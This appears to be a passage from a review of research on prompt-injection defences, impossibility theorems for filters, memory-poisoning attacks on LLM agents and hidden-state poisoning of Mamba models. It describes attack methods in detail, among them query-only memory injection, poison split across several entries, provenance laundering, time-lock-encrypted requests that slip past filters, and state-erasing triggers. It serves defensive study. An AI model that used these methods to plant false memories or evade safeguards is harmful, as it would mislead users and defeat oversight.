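| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |

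The attacker usually achieved almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly succeeded. With security rules before and after the other instructions, only 0.4% of attempts leaked anything during the first 25 rounds, and the worst leak was a fragment of the instructions. A developer who stopped testing there would have thought the defence nearly secure.

Only the output filter, a simple program outside the model that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions, prevented all leaks in testing. Deep and colleagues ran it three times by itself and three times alongside all the other defences, for 500 rounds each time. (They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.) When they combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but even the worst leak scored too low to include a secret, so layering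 imperfect defences helped a good deal.

The perfect score is limited evidence that the filter prevents leaks, because the filter blocks exact matches and the test counts only exact matches as leaks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that if the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the test would have recorded no leak. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

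More importantly, the filter wouldn't protect beliefs in the same way. It works because the defender knows the three secrets in advance and can search for them. Nobody can list every false claim an attacker might plant, and a dishonest recommendation of a cloud provider can be worded exactly like an honest one. Deep and colleagues also didn't test attacks that build up over several turns of conversation.

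### An older warning from Go

Sceptics can also cite *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers repeated adversarial training many times on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Earlier researchers had trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games by exploiting its poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring. People can easily learn to avoid this weakness, and even amateurs could beat the adversary.

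Go should be a favourable case for defenders because Go programs play far better than people, an opponent can make only legal moves, and making a program robust does not weaken its ordinary play.

Tseng and colleagues put the Go program KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and then a new adversary learned to beat the program. By the end, the program could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But the final adversary, trained with 26% as much computation as the program, beat it about 90% of the time. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games.

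Both adversaries still built rings. The training had taught KataGo to handle particular versions of the attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Changing the type of neural network didn't help either, since a transformer-based program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions before each move. The final adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games against a much deeper search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. Adversarial training generalised badly in their experiments, which doesn't show that it always will.

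### A proof about filters

However many defences attackers break, the next one might hold. Some sceptics therefore look for a proof. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter D that rewrites every prompt before the model reads it. Each prompt x has a score f(x) for how badly the model would behave if it read x. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They make three assumptions:

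- The functions f and D are continuous, so a small enough change to a prompt makes only a small change to its score and to the rewritten version.
- The filter leaves safe prompts alone: D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- The space of prompts is connected, which means that it has no gaps dividing it into separate pieces, and it contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

There is a proof that some prompt z has a score of exactly τ and passes through the filter unchanged, so the filter can't bring every prompt's score below τ.

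The first step of the proof is to show that there is a prompt z that isn't safe but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because f is continuous, every safe prompt has only safe prompts immediately around it. If the safe prompts also never came arbitrarily close to a prompt outside their set, they would form a separate piece, which contradicts the assumption that the space is connected.

Some sequence of safe prompts x₁, x₂, x₃, … approaches z. Their scores are all below τ, so by continuity f(z) can't be above τ. Since z isn't safe, f(z) can't be below τ either, so f(z) = τ. The filter doesn't change safe prompts, so D(xₙ) = xₙ for every n, and D(xₙ) approaches z. By continuity, D(xₙ) also approaches D(z). Therefore D(z) = z.

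For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged, so it can't move 0.5 without a sudden jump.

### Stronger versions

Bhatt and colleagues get further results by limiting how fast things can change. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the score and K that of the filter. For a prompt x at distance δ from z, the score after filtering is at least

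τ − LKδ

The filter therefore can't push the scores of prompts near z far below the threshold. This limit alone doesn't make the filter fail, because a score slightly below the threshold still counts as safe.

A real failure also requires the score to rise fast enough near z. The filter keeps z in place and can send x no further than Kδ from z, so it moves x by at most (K + 1)δ. Let ℓ be the largest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its filtered version. The filter can then lower the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)δ. If the score rises by more than this from z to x, x stays unsafe after filtering.

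Suppose ℓ and K are both 1, a borderline prompt scores τ, and the score rises by 5 per unit of distance from it in some direction. A prompt 0.1 away in that direction scores τ + 0.5. The filter can lower this by at most 0.2, so the prompt still scores at least τ + 0.3. Prompts close to it also stay above τ after filtering, so the filter fails on a region of prompts.

Bhatt and colleagues also extend the first theorem to conversations. The score and the filter may both change from turn to turn and depend on everything said so far. If the assumptions hold at each turn, there is always a prompt that scores exactly τ and passes through the filter unchanged.

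### How much the theorem rules out

The basic theorem guarantees only that some prompt scoring exactly at the threshold passes unchanged, so a defender can leave a margin below the point where harm begins. In the example with numbers from 0 to 1, suppose that real harm starts at 0.5. The defender sets τ at 0.49 and uses the filter D(x) = min(x, 0.49), which is continuous, leaves every number below 0.49 unchanged, and never outputs a number above 0.49. The theorem still holds, because 0.49 passes unchanged, but 0.49 is harmless. The only drawback is that the filter slightly alters the harmless prompts between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues likewise advise defenders to set the threshold where borderline behaviour does no harm.

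The result about unsafe regions can't be avoided this way, but its extra condition depends on the filter itself. A filter that moves prompts straight towards safety lowers their scores quickly, which makes ℓ large and the condition fail. Experiments by Bhatt and colleagues on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, illustrate this. They scored 82 kinds of prompt, of which 66 were unsafe, and arranged them on a grid. Simulated filters that could move a prompt up to eight steps across the grid towards safety left none unsafe, and the theorem didn't apply to those filters. To test a case where it did, Bhatt and colleagues built a filter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of safety. The theorem correctly predicted that three kinds of prompt would stay unsafe, but a defender would have no reason to use such a filter.

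The space of real prompts also isn't connected, because prompts are strings of characters and no string lies halfway between "yes" and "no". Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores. But the prompt z may then lie in a gap between real prompts, where it matches no text that anyone could type.

They therefore prove a separate result for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't need continuity. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. Suppose the filter turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt D(u). Since D(u) is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. So u and D(u), which differ because only one is safe, both become D(u).

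A filter that replaces every hostile prompt with the same blank message keeps the details of the attack from the model. That is the filter's purpose, so the loss is hardly a problem for defenders. The only practical warning is that any record of attacks must come from the text before filtering.

The theorem does not cover many real defences. Bhatt and colleagues list training, changes to the model's design, output filters, human review, and filters that reject prompts instead of rewriting them. An ordinary classifier that blocks suspicious text is a filter of this last kind.

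The extension to conversations adds little about lasting shifts. It applies the same theorem separately to each turn, so it implies that each turn has a borderline prompt but doesn't connect one turn to the next. It gives no rate at which a belief shift d(t) would grow, and an attacker who sent the borderline prompt every time might achieve nothing.

### Limits on filters that reject

A simpler argument does apply to filters that reject. Suppose that a filter sees only the text of a page. Let V be the total variation distance between hostile and honest pages, which is the largest difference between the shares of the two that any test of the text could pick out. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The pages that the filter flags are one such test, so

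share of hostile pages flagged ≤ share of honest pages flagged + V

If V is 0.3, a filter that flags 1% of honest pages can catch at most 31% of hostile ones, whatever method it uses. An attacker who imitates honest text well can make V small. This is easier when planting a false belief than when injecting a command, because paid praise of a product can read like sincere praise. The bound no longer applies in this form if the filter also uses the text's origin. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly argues that defences hold up better when they use properties that attackers can't easily change, such as origin.

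Even if hostile and honest texts differ, a filter may lack the computing time to notice. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires solving the puzzle, then hides the encrypted request in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and obey the request, but a filter with much less computing time can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

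Companies want filters that run much faster than their models, so this assumption is realistic. But the theorem shows only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues build a special model that finds and solves hidden puzzles. They concede that its behaviour may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. The proof also assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has no access to the model's internals, so it doesn't cover training or filters that read the model's activations.

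Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, including some that use more computation than the model. Filtering outputs is difficult because the harm in an answer may be hard to recognise, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Many false beliefs are similarly hard to recognise, since someone may have to investigate the world to find out that a recommendation is bad.

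Other theorems come from logic. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) uses results such as the undecidability of the halting problem, which means that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For the same reason, no guard can enforce a rule such as "never write a program that would eventually delete the user's files" without error. The theorem doesn't establish how often a guard will err, which could be once in a billion cases or half the time.

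Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to make the broader claim that some hostile prompts will get past any set of guardrails, but his proof doesn't establish this. It shows that we can't prove that no program shorter than a certain length can output a given prompt. A guardrail can block the prompt without such a proof. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample to his claim. It would be useless, but his theorem doesn't assume that guardrails must be useful.

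### The defenders' reply

Defenders can accept most of the experimental results and still want defences that make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Even Nasr and colleagues call classifiers limited but useful, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

Some defenders would move the decision out of the model. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a monitor withdraws certain tools as soon as an assistant reads untrusted text. If the monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, a theorem guarantees that the injection is harmless, however easily the text can fool the model. The guarantee assumes that an injection causes only one tool call and that the monitor never returns the tools. An assistant that handles one request after another must get its tools back, so a guarantee for it requires a different theorem.

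Monitors also depend on correct rules and correct labels for what is trustworthy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attacking both, and treats as an open question whether monitors will withstand these attacks or fail as earlier defences did. A monitor that controls tools can't stop the model from believing a false page and repeating it in its answer.

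If a reliable defence must withstand the strongest attacker in the threat model, the sceptics are right about the defences that researchers have attacked hard so far. A low success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence of reliability, because an adaptive attacker is likely to do much better. But the sceptics haven't shown that every possible defence must fail. Their theorems either leave out common defences or concern specially built models, and those about perfect enforcement don't establish how often a defence would fail.

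Neither side has directly measured what happens to a model's beliefs after a successful attack. Their experiments usually end once the model has leaked a secret or called a tool.

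## The case for guarding stored memory

Researchers who study memory poisoning examine how an attack affects later sessions, after the hostile text has left the conversation. Advocates of guarding stored memory expect attackers to fool the model sometimes, whatever its developers do, so they want to control what a system may save, what it may retrieve and what it may do based on a retrieved memory. Software outside the model can enforce these rules, so fooling the model doesn't change them.

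*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for defending memory separately. An ordinary prompt injection must be in front of the model each time it has an effect, but a memory attack needs only one successful write. A false entry can also look exactly like a true one. Suppose a document states that staff normally log in to the office network at a certain web address. Nothing in the sentence shows that the address belongs to an attacker, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording will let it through. A rule barring outside documents from changing login procedures would stop it.

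### The cycle of retrieving, acting and writing

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, consider an agent that does a series of tasks, each in a new session with an empty conversation. Before session t, the system searches its memory M for entries that bear on the user's request x(t):

c(t) = R(M(t−1), x(t))

The agent reads these entries along with the request and does the task. The system then updates the memory:

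M(t) = U(M(t−1), session t)

Here, U stands for the whole writing process, which may add entries and may also rewrite, merge or link old ones. "Session t" is the full record of the request, the agent's actions, the tool results and the agent's answer.

An agent's memory affects what it does in a session, and the session in turn changes the memory, so one hostile entry can lead to others. Suppose an email falsely claims that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address, and the agent saves this as a preference. When the next invoice arrives, the agent retrieves the preference, forwards the invoice and saves a summary of the session. The memory now holds a second entry, which describes the forwarding as something the agent has done before. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the system retrieves the original poisoned entry again, and propagation when it retrieves a later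 entry contaminated by it.

Poisoned entries spread if they are copied faster than the system deletes them, and die out if deletion is faster. Suppose each poisoned entry has a 5% chance per session of producing a copy and a 3% chance of being deleted. The expected number of poisoned entries then grows by a factor of 1.02 per session, or about sevenfold after 100 sessions. With a 7% chance of deletion, the factor is 0.98, and the expected number falls to about 13% of the original over the same period. This factor plays the same role as ρ in the error recursion. When it is above 1, the effect of a single attack can grow even if the attacker never returns.

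### What MemoryDojo measured

Yang and colleagues put together 155 sequences of 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They usually added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, then let the ordinary tasks continue. They compared five open-source memory systems:

- A-MEM keeps linked notes on each session.
- Graphiti stores whole sessions but retrieves short facts that it has extracted from them.
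- Letta has a core memory that the agent always sees, plus other stores that it searches.
- Mem0 extracts facts and stores only those.
- Memora links extracted facts to the full sessions they came from.

The table covers the 93 sequences that stayed within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. In each cell, the first figure is for a simple attack and the second for an optimised one. A second model optimised the attack text by rewriting it over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and results from a separate practice environment.

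| Memory system | Sequences in which the system stored the poison | Later tasks in which it retrieved the poison | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% / 98% | 90% / 93% | 21% / 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% / 100% | 33% / 31% | 8% / 9% |
| Letta | 99% / 96% | 65% / 72% | 15% / 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% / 77% | 57% / 72% | 8% / 21% |
| Memora | 98% / 99% | 86% / 93% | 20% / 30% |

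Four of the systems stored the hostile text almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose after storage. Graphiti kept the text but often left it out of the facts it retrieved. Optimising the text raised the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed it by 2 to 31 percentage points. With Letta, most of the increase came from the agent obeying the text more often once it was retrieved, in 64% of tasks for the optimised text compared with 24% for the simple text.

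The optimised attack was also more effective in later tasks than in the session when an agent first read it. Agents using A-MEM obeyed it in 19% of those first sessions, but in 44% of later tasks. The other four systems showed the same pattern, although the simple attack was less effective in later tasks. A developer who tests only the first session could therefore badly underestimate an optimised attack.

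Poisoned memory is harder to clean up once it propagates, because a defender who finds and deletes the original entry may leave several later copies or rewritten versions behind. Under the simple attack, an average of 28% of the sessions that retrieved poison across the five systems retrieved at least one of these later entries. Under the optimised attack, the average was 50%.

However, honest memories compete with poisoned ones. In sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the attack generally became less effective over time. The exception was Letta, where the agent still obeyed in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. This fits Letta's design, since the agent sees the core memory in every session. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 honest conversations before the attack, agents obeyed in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But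 with Memora the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs, so the risk to each user can be high even when the rate per task is low.

MemoryDojo tests no defences, and most of its attacks are meant to make the agent take an action, such as sending an email or transferring ten dollars. One comes closer to planting a belief, because its goal is to make the agent recommend a particular hotel.

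### How strong the attacks are

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that requires only the ability to ask an agent questions. The attacker adds text to ordinary-looking questions to make the agent wrongly link one subject to another, such as one patient's identity number to another patient's records. The attacker then shortens the added text step by step, so that the agent saves the false link with little trace of the text that caused it. If other users share the agent's memory, their questions about the first patient may bring up the second patient's records.

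MINJA got its entries into memory more than 95% of the time and succeeded in more than 70% of cases on most datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that nearly empty memories had made the attack too easy, so they tried it on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. With six honest entries already in memory, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and zero.

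This system retrieved only three entries at a time. When Sunil and colleagues raised the number to ten, the attack recovered to 38% and 27%. Retrieving more entries gives an agent more honest context but also makes it more likely to retrieve poisoned ones. The test used one pair of patients, one question and two older, small models, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The result is still consistent with MemoryDojo's finding that honest memories offer some protection.

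An attacker can respond by wording a false memory to closely match questions the user is likely to ask. Pulipaka and colleagues included this step in their attack on six recent models. A hostile document got the false entry saved in 64% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8% with GPT-5.5 when the model managed its own memory and the goal was to plant a preference, belief or habit. The table gives the results in later conversations as ranges across the six models.

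| Stage | Question related to the false memory | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| System retrieves the memory | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Memory influences the model, once retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 41–74% | 0–1% |

In these tests a separate program chose which memories to retrieve. The last row also counts attacks in which the assistant never saved the false memory. False memories mostly had no effect until their subject came up, so a general check of the assistant's behaviour would probably miss them.

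Pulipaka and colleagues also selected 25 attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. Evidence of real use is weaker, since Microsoft's count of company prompts covers only attempts and doesn't show how many succeeded.

An agent's design makes a large difference to how vulnerable its memory is. Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the same language model. HERMES saves information more freely and gives the model its memory at the start of every session. OpenClaw is more selective and reads its memory only when the model chooses to search it. Averaged over the types of attack, poison both entered the memory and influenced a later session in about 43% of cases with HERMES and 5% with OpenClaw. The features that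 make HERMES more exposed also help it learn from experience, so a developer can't remove the risk just by copying OpenClaw's settings.

### Poison in pieces

Many defences examine each entry before the system saves it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) test this approach with 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the simplest, one entry contains the whole falsehood. In the second, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several entries. For instance, one note records that a company has two server environments, another says that the new one is faster, and a third gives an address for the new one. Each note is plausible by itself, but together they direct the agent to the attacker's server. In the third, the entry is an instruction that takes effect only in a certain situation, such as work on the monthly financial report.

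Without a defence, these attacks produced the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on which of ten models Gao and colleagues used. Checking entries before saving them to memory stopped many of the single false entries but was unreliable against the other two kinds of attack. When the system decides whether to save the first note about the servers, the harmful combination doesn't yet exist.

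To find out which entries are responsible for an answer, Gao and colleagues remove them and measure how much the answer changes. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes from removing each of two entries alone, and Δ₁₂ the change from removing both. Their measure of interaction is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

Suppose a false answer needs both entries, and a switch to the true answer scores 1. Removing either entry or both corrects the answer, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries are instead two copies of the same falsehood, removing only one changes nothing because the other remains, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A defender who tests entries by removing them one at a time would judge both copies harmless. This is a serious weakness if poison spreads as it did in MemoryDojo.

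Splitting an attack across several entries also resembles the drifting sensor in Mo and Sinopoli's work. If a system checks each new entry against its memory, every falsehood it accepts makes the next one look more consistent. An attacker might move a stored belief a long way through entries that each differ little from the last. A check at retrieval can examine several entries together, but only those the system retrieves, so no check at a single stage covers all these attacks.

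### Screening entries and resetting the memory

A screen may be unreliable even at the stage it guards, because it often relies on a language model's judgement. Sunil and colleagues gave each proposed entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based partly on whether a model considered it safe and relevant. The screen rejected all 23 entries it examined with GPT-4o-mini, including legitimate ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with a perfect score, 54 of which were malicious.

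A second check at retrieval was meant to ignore entries with low scores and gradually lower the scores of old ones. It would not have removed any of the 82 entries, because they all had perfect scores. The two checks shared the same mistake, which is a risk whenever one layer relies on another's scores. Lowering scores with age also affects true memories in the same way as false ones.

Instructing models to guard their memory has given mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues used a program to refine a set of warnings against saving memories from outside text. With Kimi-K2.6, the warnings cut the share of false memories saved from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to them raised it to 64.6%. The same warnings kept the rate at zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even under the adapted attack. Results differ between models, so developers would have to repeat such tests for every model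 they use.

Filters for ordinary prompt injection also miss many memory-poisoning attacks. Dash and colleagues tested four. The best, PromptArmor, detected 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like normal facts or past experiences. Adapting it to memory attacks didn't improve these results.

Guarding memory both when it is saved and when it is retrieved may work better than guarding one stage. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) hid instructions in emails and got them into an agent's memory about 98% of the time. About 60% later influenced the agent. Their defence combines a policy on what the agent may save, set at one of three levels of strictness, with an optional screen that reads each memory on retrieval. They report that it greatly reduces the attack's success with little loss of usefulness.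 But they designed both the attack and the defence, so their results are weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who sets out to beat it.

If prevention fails, the defender can reset the memory. Suppose an attack arrives in session 10 and the defender discovers it after session 60. Restoring a copy of the memory from before session 10 removes the original entry and every entry derived from it, without anyone needing to find them. It also removes everything legitimate the agent learnt in those 51 sessions. The defender could rebuild the memory from the records of those sessions, but the poison may have influenced some of them. A reset also leaves in place the emails, files and calendar entries that the agent created in the meantime, and the poison can return if the agent later reads one of them.

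### Binding authority to origin

Another approach is to stop judging what a memory says and look only at where it came from. A simple source label is easy to lose, though. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which hostile content can shed its origin, which he calls laundering:

- The agent summarises a web page in its own words, and the summary looks like the agent's own note.
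- A trusted tool receives hostile text and returns it in its output.
- The attacker plants the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

Louck's scheme assigns a label when the system writes an entry, according to the channel through which the information arrived. It never uses the content. Anything that the agent derives from the entry gets a label no higher than the least trusted item that went into it:

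label of result ≤ lowest label among the inputs

A summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, however harmless it looks. The output of a trusted tool is also untrusted if the tool has received untrusted input.

A gate outside the model then checks each consequential action, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data. If the agent tries to pay an account whose number came from an untrusted memory, the gate allows the payment only if at least two independent trusted sources support that number, for example the company's supplier register and its bank. Copies of a web page don't count as trusted sources, however many there are. Without that support, the gate asks the user. The user's approval covers one action with a stated recipient and amount, so an attacker can't reuse it for another payment or change the recipient afterwards.

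### What the computer checked

Louck wrote a simplified model of the scheme in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely, and used a program to search every state the model could reach. The model had three memory slots, allowed at most two sessions and required two trusted sources. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted entry caused a consequential action without either two independent trusted sources or the user's approval. When Louck replaced the rule with one based on content or on a derivation record that an attacker could break, the program found a successful attack in which the agent saves untrusted text, paraphrases it and then acts on it.

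A system in use has far more than three entries, so Louck also had the program check that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, even from safe states the model never reaches. This is the reasoning behind an invariant set. He argues by hand that none of these steps depends on the number of entries or sessions. The argument is convincing for a rule this simple, but the program has not checked the general version.

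The proof assumes that the labels are correct and that the gate knows which memory supplied each account number or address. Safety then follows almost directly, because the gate permits only actions that meet the safety condition. The proof is useful mainly because it shows that, within the model, nothing can bypass the gate. A real system is most likely to fail by violating the assumptions.

### Tests of origin binding

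Louck reproduced four published memory attacks and ran them on eight language models. An undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 38.2% of runs. Having a language model judge the content of memories reduced this to 12.0%, and tracking how entries derived from one another reduced it to 19.6%. With origin binding, none of 1,152 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

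He also ran up to eight other sessions between the attack and the point where it could take effect. The undefended agent still acted on the poisoned memory in 51% to 61% of trials, while the protected agent never did, because the label stays the same however long the attacker waits. In another test, an attacker who knew the scheme added forged claims that a bank or finance department had confirmed the information. These also failed, because the gate counts only confirmations that arrive through trusted channels.

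The gate follows a fixed rule, so a perfect score shows mainly that the software applied the rule correctly in these scenarios. Louck concedes that some of his tests traced values back to memories by comparing text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. A real system would need to carry the label with every piece of data. All these results come from Louck, who designed the gate and also built the versions of the rival defences. One of those defences assumes that the memory is clean, so it had little chance of doing well.

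### Protecting actions without protecting beliefs

Louck's scheme doesn't aim to stop a false memory from influencing what the model believes or says. He reports that false memories still often biased the model's answers under every defence he tested, including his own. In Microsoft's example, the assistant's recommendation of a cloud provider is only an answer, so the gate would let it through. The system could show the finance chief that the claim came from an untrusted source, which might help, but the belief shift d(t) could be as large as without the defence.

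A shifted belief can also affect actions that the gate does check. Suppose the company lets its assistant choose between two approved suppliers. If a false memory makes the assistant prefer the worse one, the payment still passes, because the supplier register and the bank confirm only that the account is genuine. The gate also can't stop harm from inaction, as when an agent ignores a warning because it falsely remembers that such warnings are routine.

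A stricter rule would protect the belief as well. If the system never showed the model memories from untrusted sources, a hostile web page could not influence a later session through memory. But the agent would also lose everything it had learnt from legitimate web pages, emails and documents. If the system shows such memories with a warning label, the model has to decide how much weight to give them, and an attacker can try to influence that decision. Louck's compromise gives up protecting the agent's answers in order to keep what the agent has learnt.

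Asking the user has limits too. A finance chief who has just read a persuasive recommendation may well approve the payment. The gate has to request approval more often when ordinary actions lack two independent trusted sources, and Louck has not measured how common that is outside his tests. If the requests come too often, users may start approving them without reading them.

### When a trusted source is wrong

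The scheme requires two sources because one may be compromised. Louck tested this with three models by letting the attacker control some of the trusted sources.

| Sources under the attacker's control | Sources required | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent | 3 | 0% |
| Two with a shared owner, counted separately | 2 | 67% |
| Two with a shared owner, counted as one | 2 | 0% |

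Requiring more sources means an attacker has to compromise more of them, but the user will also have to approve honest actions more often. The extra sources help only if they are independent. Suppose each of two registers has the wrong account number for 1% of suppliers. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong for only about one supplier in 10,000. If both copy from the same database, they will be wrong together for one supplier in 100, and the gate will count the shared error as confirmation. Labels record only who supplied a claim, so they can't reveal an honest mistake by a trusted source.

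The user's own channel is hard to protect. In MINJA the attacker is an ordinary user, so a shared memory can't trust every user's words equally. Louck's threat model counts other users' messages as untrusted, but the software must then keep track of which user supplied each entry. The links that Microsoft found create a different problem, because they supply a prompt on behalf of the person who clicks. If the assistant treats that prompt as though the user had typed it, the false memory will be labelled as trusted from the start. To prevent this, the assistant would have to distinguish what the user typed from what a link supplied.

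## Whether the shift fades within a sequence or conversation

Guarding stored memory doesn't stop a shift that causes harm within a single conversation. Many proofs that cover a long sequence hold only if the effects of old perturbations fade, whereas sceptics expect them to last or even grow. Researchers have tested whether the effects fade in the hidden states of recurrent models and in the text of conversations. They found very fast forgetting in hidden states, but the attacker caused it and benefited from it.

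### How a short text can erase a hidden state

Mamba is a design for language models that works without attention. It keeps a hidden state h of fixed size and updates it after each token (a word or part of a word):

h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + B(t)x(t)

Here x(t) is the new token, B(t) sets how strongly the model writes it into the state, and A(t) sets how much of the old state the model keeps. A(t) multiplies each stored number by a factor between 0 and 1:

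factor = exp(−aΔ(t))

The constant a comes from training, but the step size Δ(t) depends on the current token, so whoever writes the text has some control over what the model forgets, as with an LSTM's gates. If a is 1, a token with Δ = 0.01 keeps 99% of a stored number, while a token with Δ = 1.2 keeps only 30%. Six tokens in a row with Δ = 1.2 leave 0.07%.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, turned this into an attack in January. The first tokens of a short trigger shrink the old state, and the last one writes something large over what remains. To test this, they built six-token triggers by trying 1,000 random tokens at each position and keeping the best. They then compared the first layer's state after a text plus the trigger with its state after the trigger alone. With the best trigger, the two states had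 a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

In the error recursion, such a trigger gives the update a very low ρ, so models that have read different texts end up in nearly the same state, as the stability theorems require. But here the earlier texts are honest, and the user wants the model to remember the difference between them. Contraction erases the effects of earlier text whether or not it is adversarial, so the same trigger would also erase an earlier attack.

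The belief shift d(t) can fade even if the trigger has erased a fact, because the clean run may later forget the fact too. A theorem that d(t) falls to zero would therefore hold for a model that soon forgets everything, whether or not it is attacked.

### What the triggers did to real models

Le Mercier and colleagues measured the damage with a reading test called RoBench-25. A model reads the abstract of a scientific paper, then a trigger, then six other abstracts, and finally answers true-or-false questions about the first one. About 1,600 tokens separate the trigger from the questions, so the test detects only effects that last at least that long. The score is

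skill = (accuracy − 0.5)/0.5

with negative values counted as zero. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1.

The table gives the results for seven triggers in ordinary language, which an attacker could write without access to the model.

| Model | Design | No trigger | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.017–0.200 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.004–0.138 |
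| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.983–1.000 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.992–1.000 |

Mamba was weak to begin with, answering 62% of questions correctly (a skill of 0.242). Across prompts with and without warnings and reminders, five of the seven triggers lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points. The other two had no statistically significant effect.

Neither Transformer gives a clean comparison with Mamba. Pythia is the same size as Mamba and learned from the same data, but it scored close to chance even without a trigger, so a trigger could hardly lower its score. SmolLM3 started well above chance and its score barely fell, but its developers had trained it to follow instructions, and Mamba's had not. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-trained Mamba of similar size with which to separate the effect of the design from that of the training.

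They also tested whether Mamba was simply obeying an instruction to forget. Mamba's accuracy fell by 5.4 points when the trigger imitated the end of a task but included a notice that the content would be kept, and by 7.5 points when a nearly identical trigger included a notice that the content would be deleted. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on that instruction.

Le Mercier and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt their claim that the erasure is irreversible. In one version of the test, they reminded the model just before the questions to concentrate on the first abstract. Mamba's score rose under all seven triggers, from an average of 0.09 to 0.17, while its score without a trigger rose only from 0.242 to 0.275. A reminder can't restore information that has left the state, so some of the loss may come from Mamba failing to use information it still had, although each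 score is based on only 240 questions.

Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model, combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which make up seven-eighths of the total. But the ordinary triggers barely affected it, probably because its attention layers can access the original text. It failed completely only under a trigger that an automated search had optimised using Mamba's internals. That trigger contained the special marker that ends documents in training data. The same trigger reduced Pythia, which has no recurrent state, to guessing, so the marker itself may have caused the failure. Three instruction-trained Transformers resisted the trigger.

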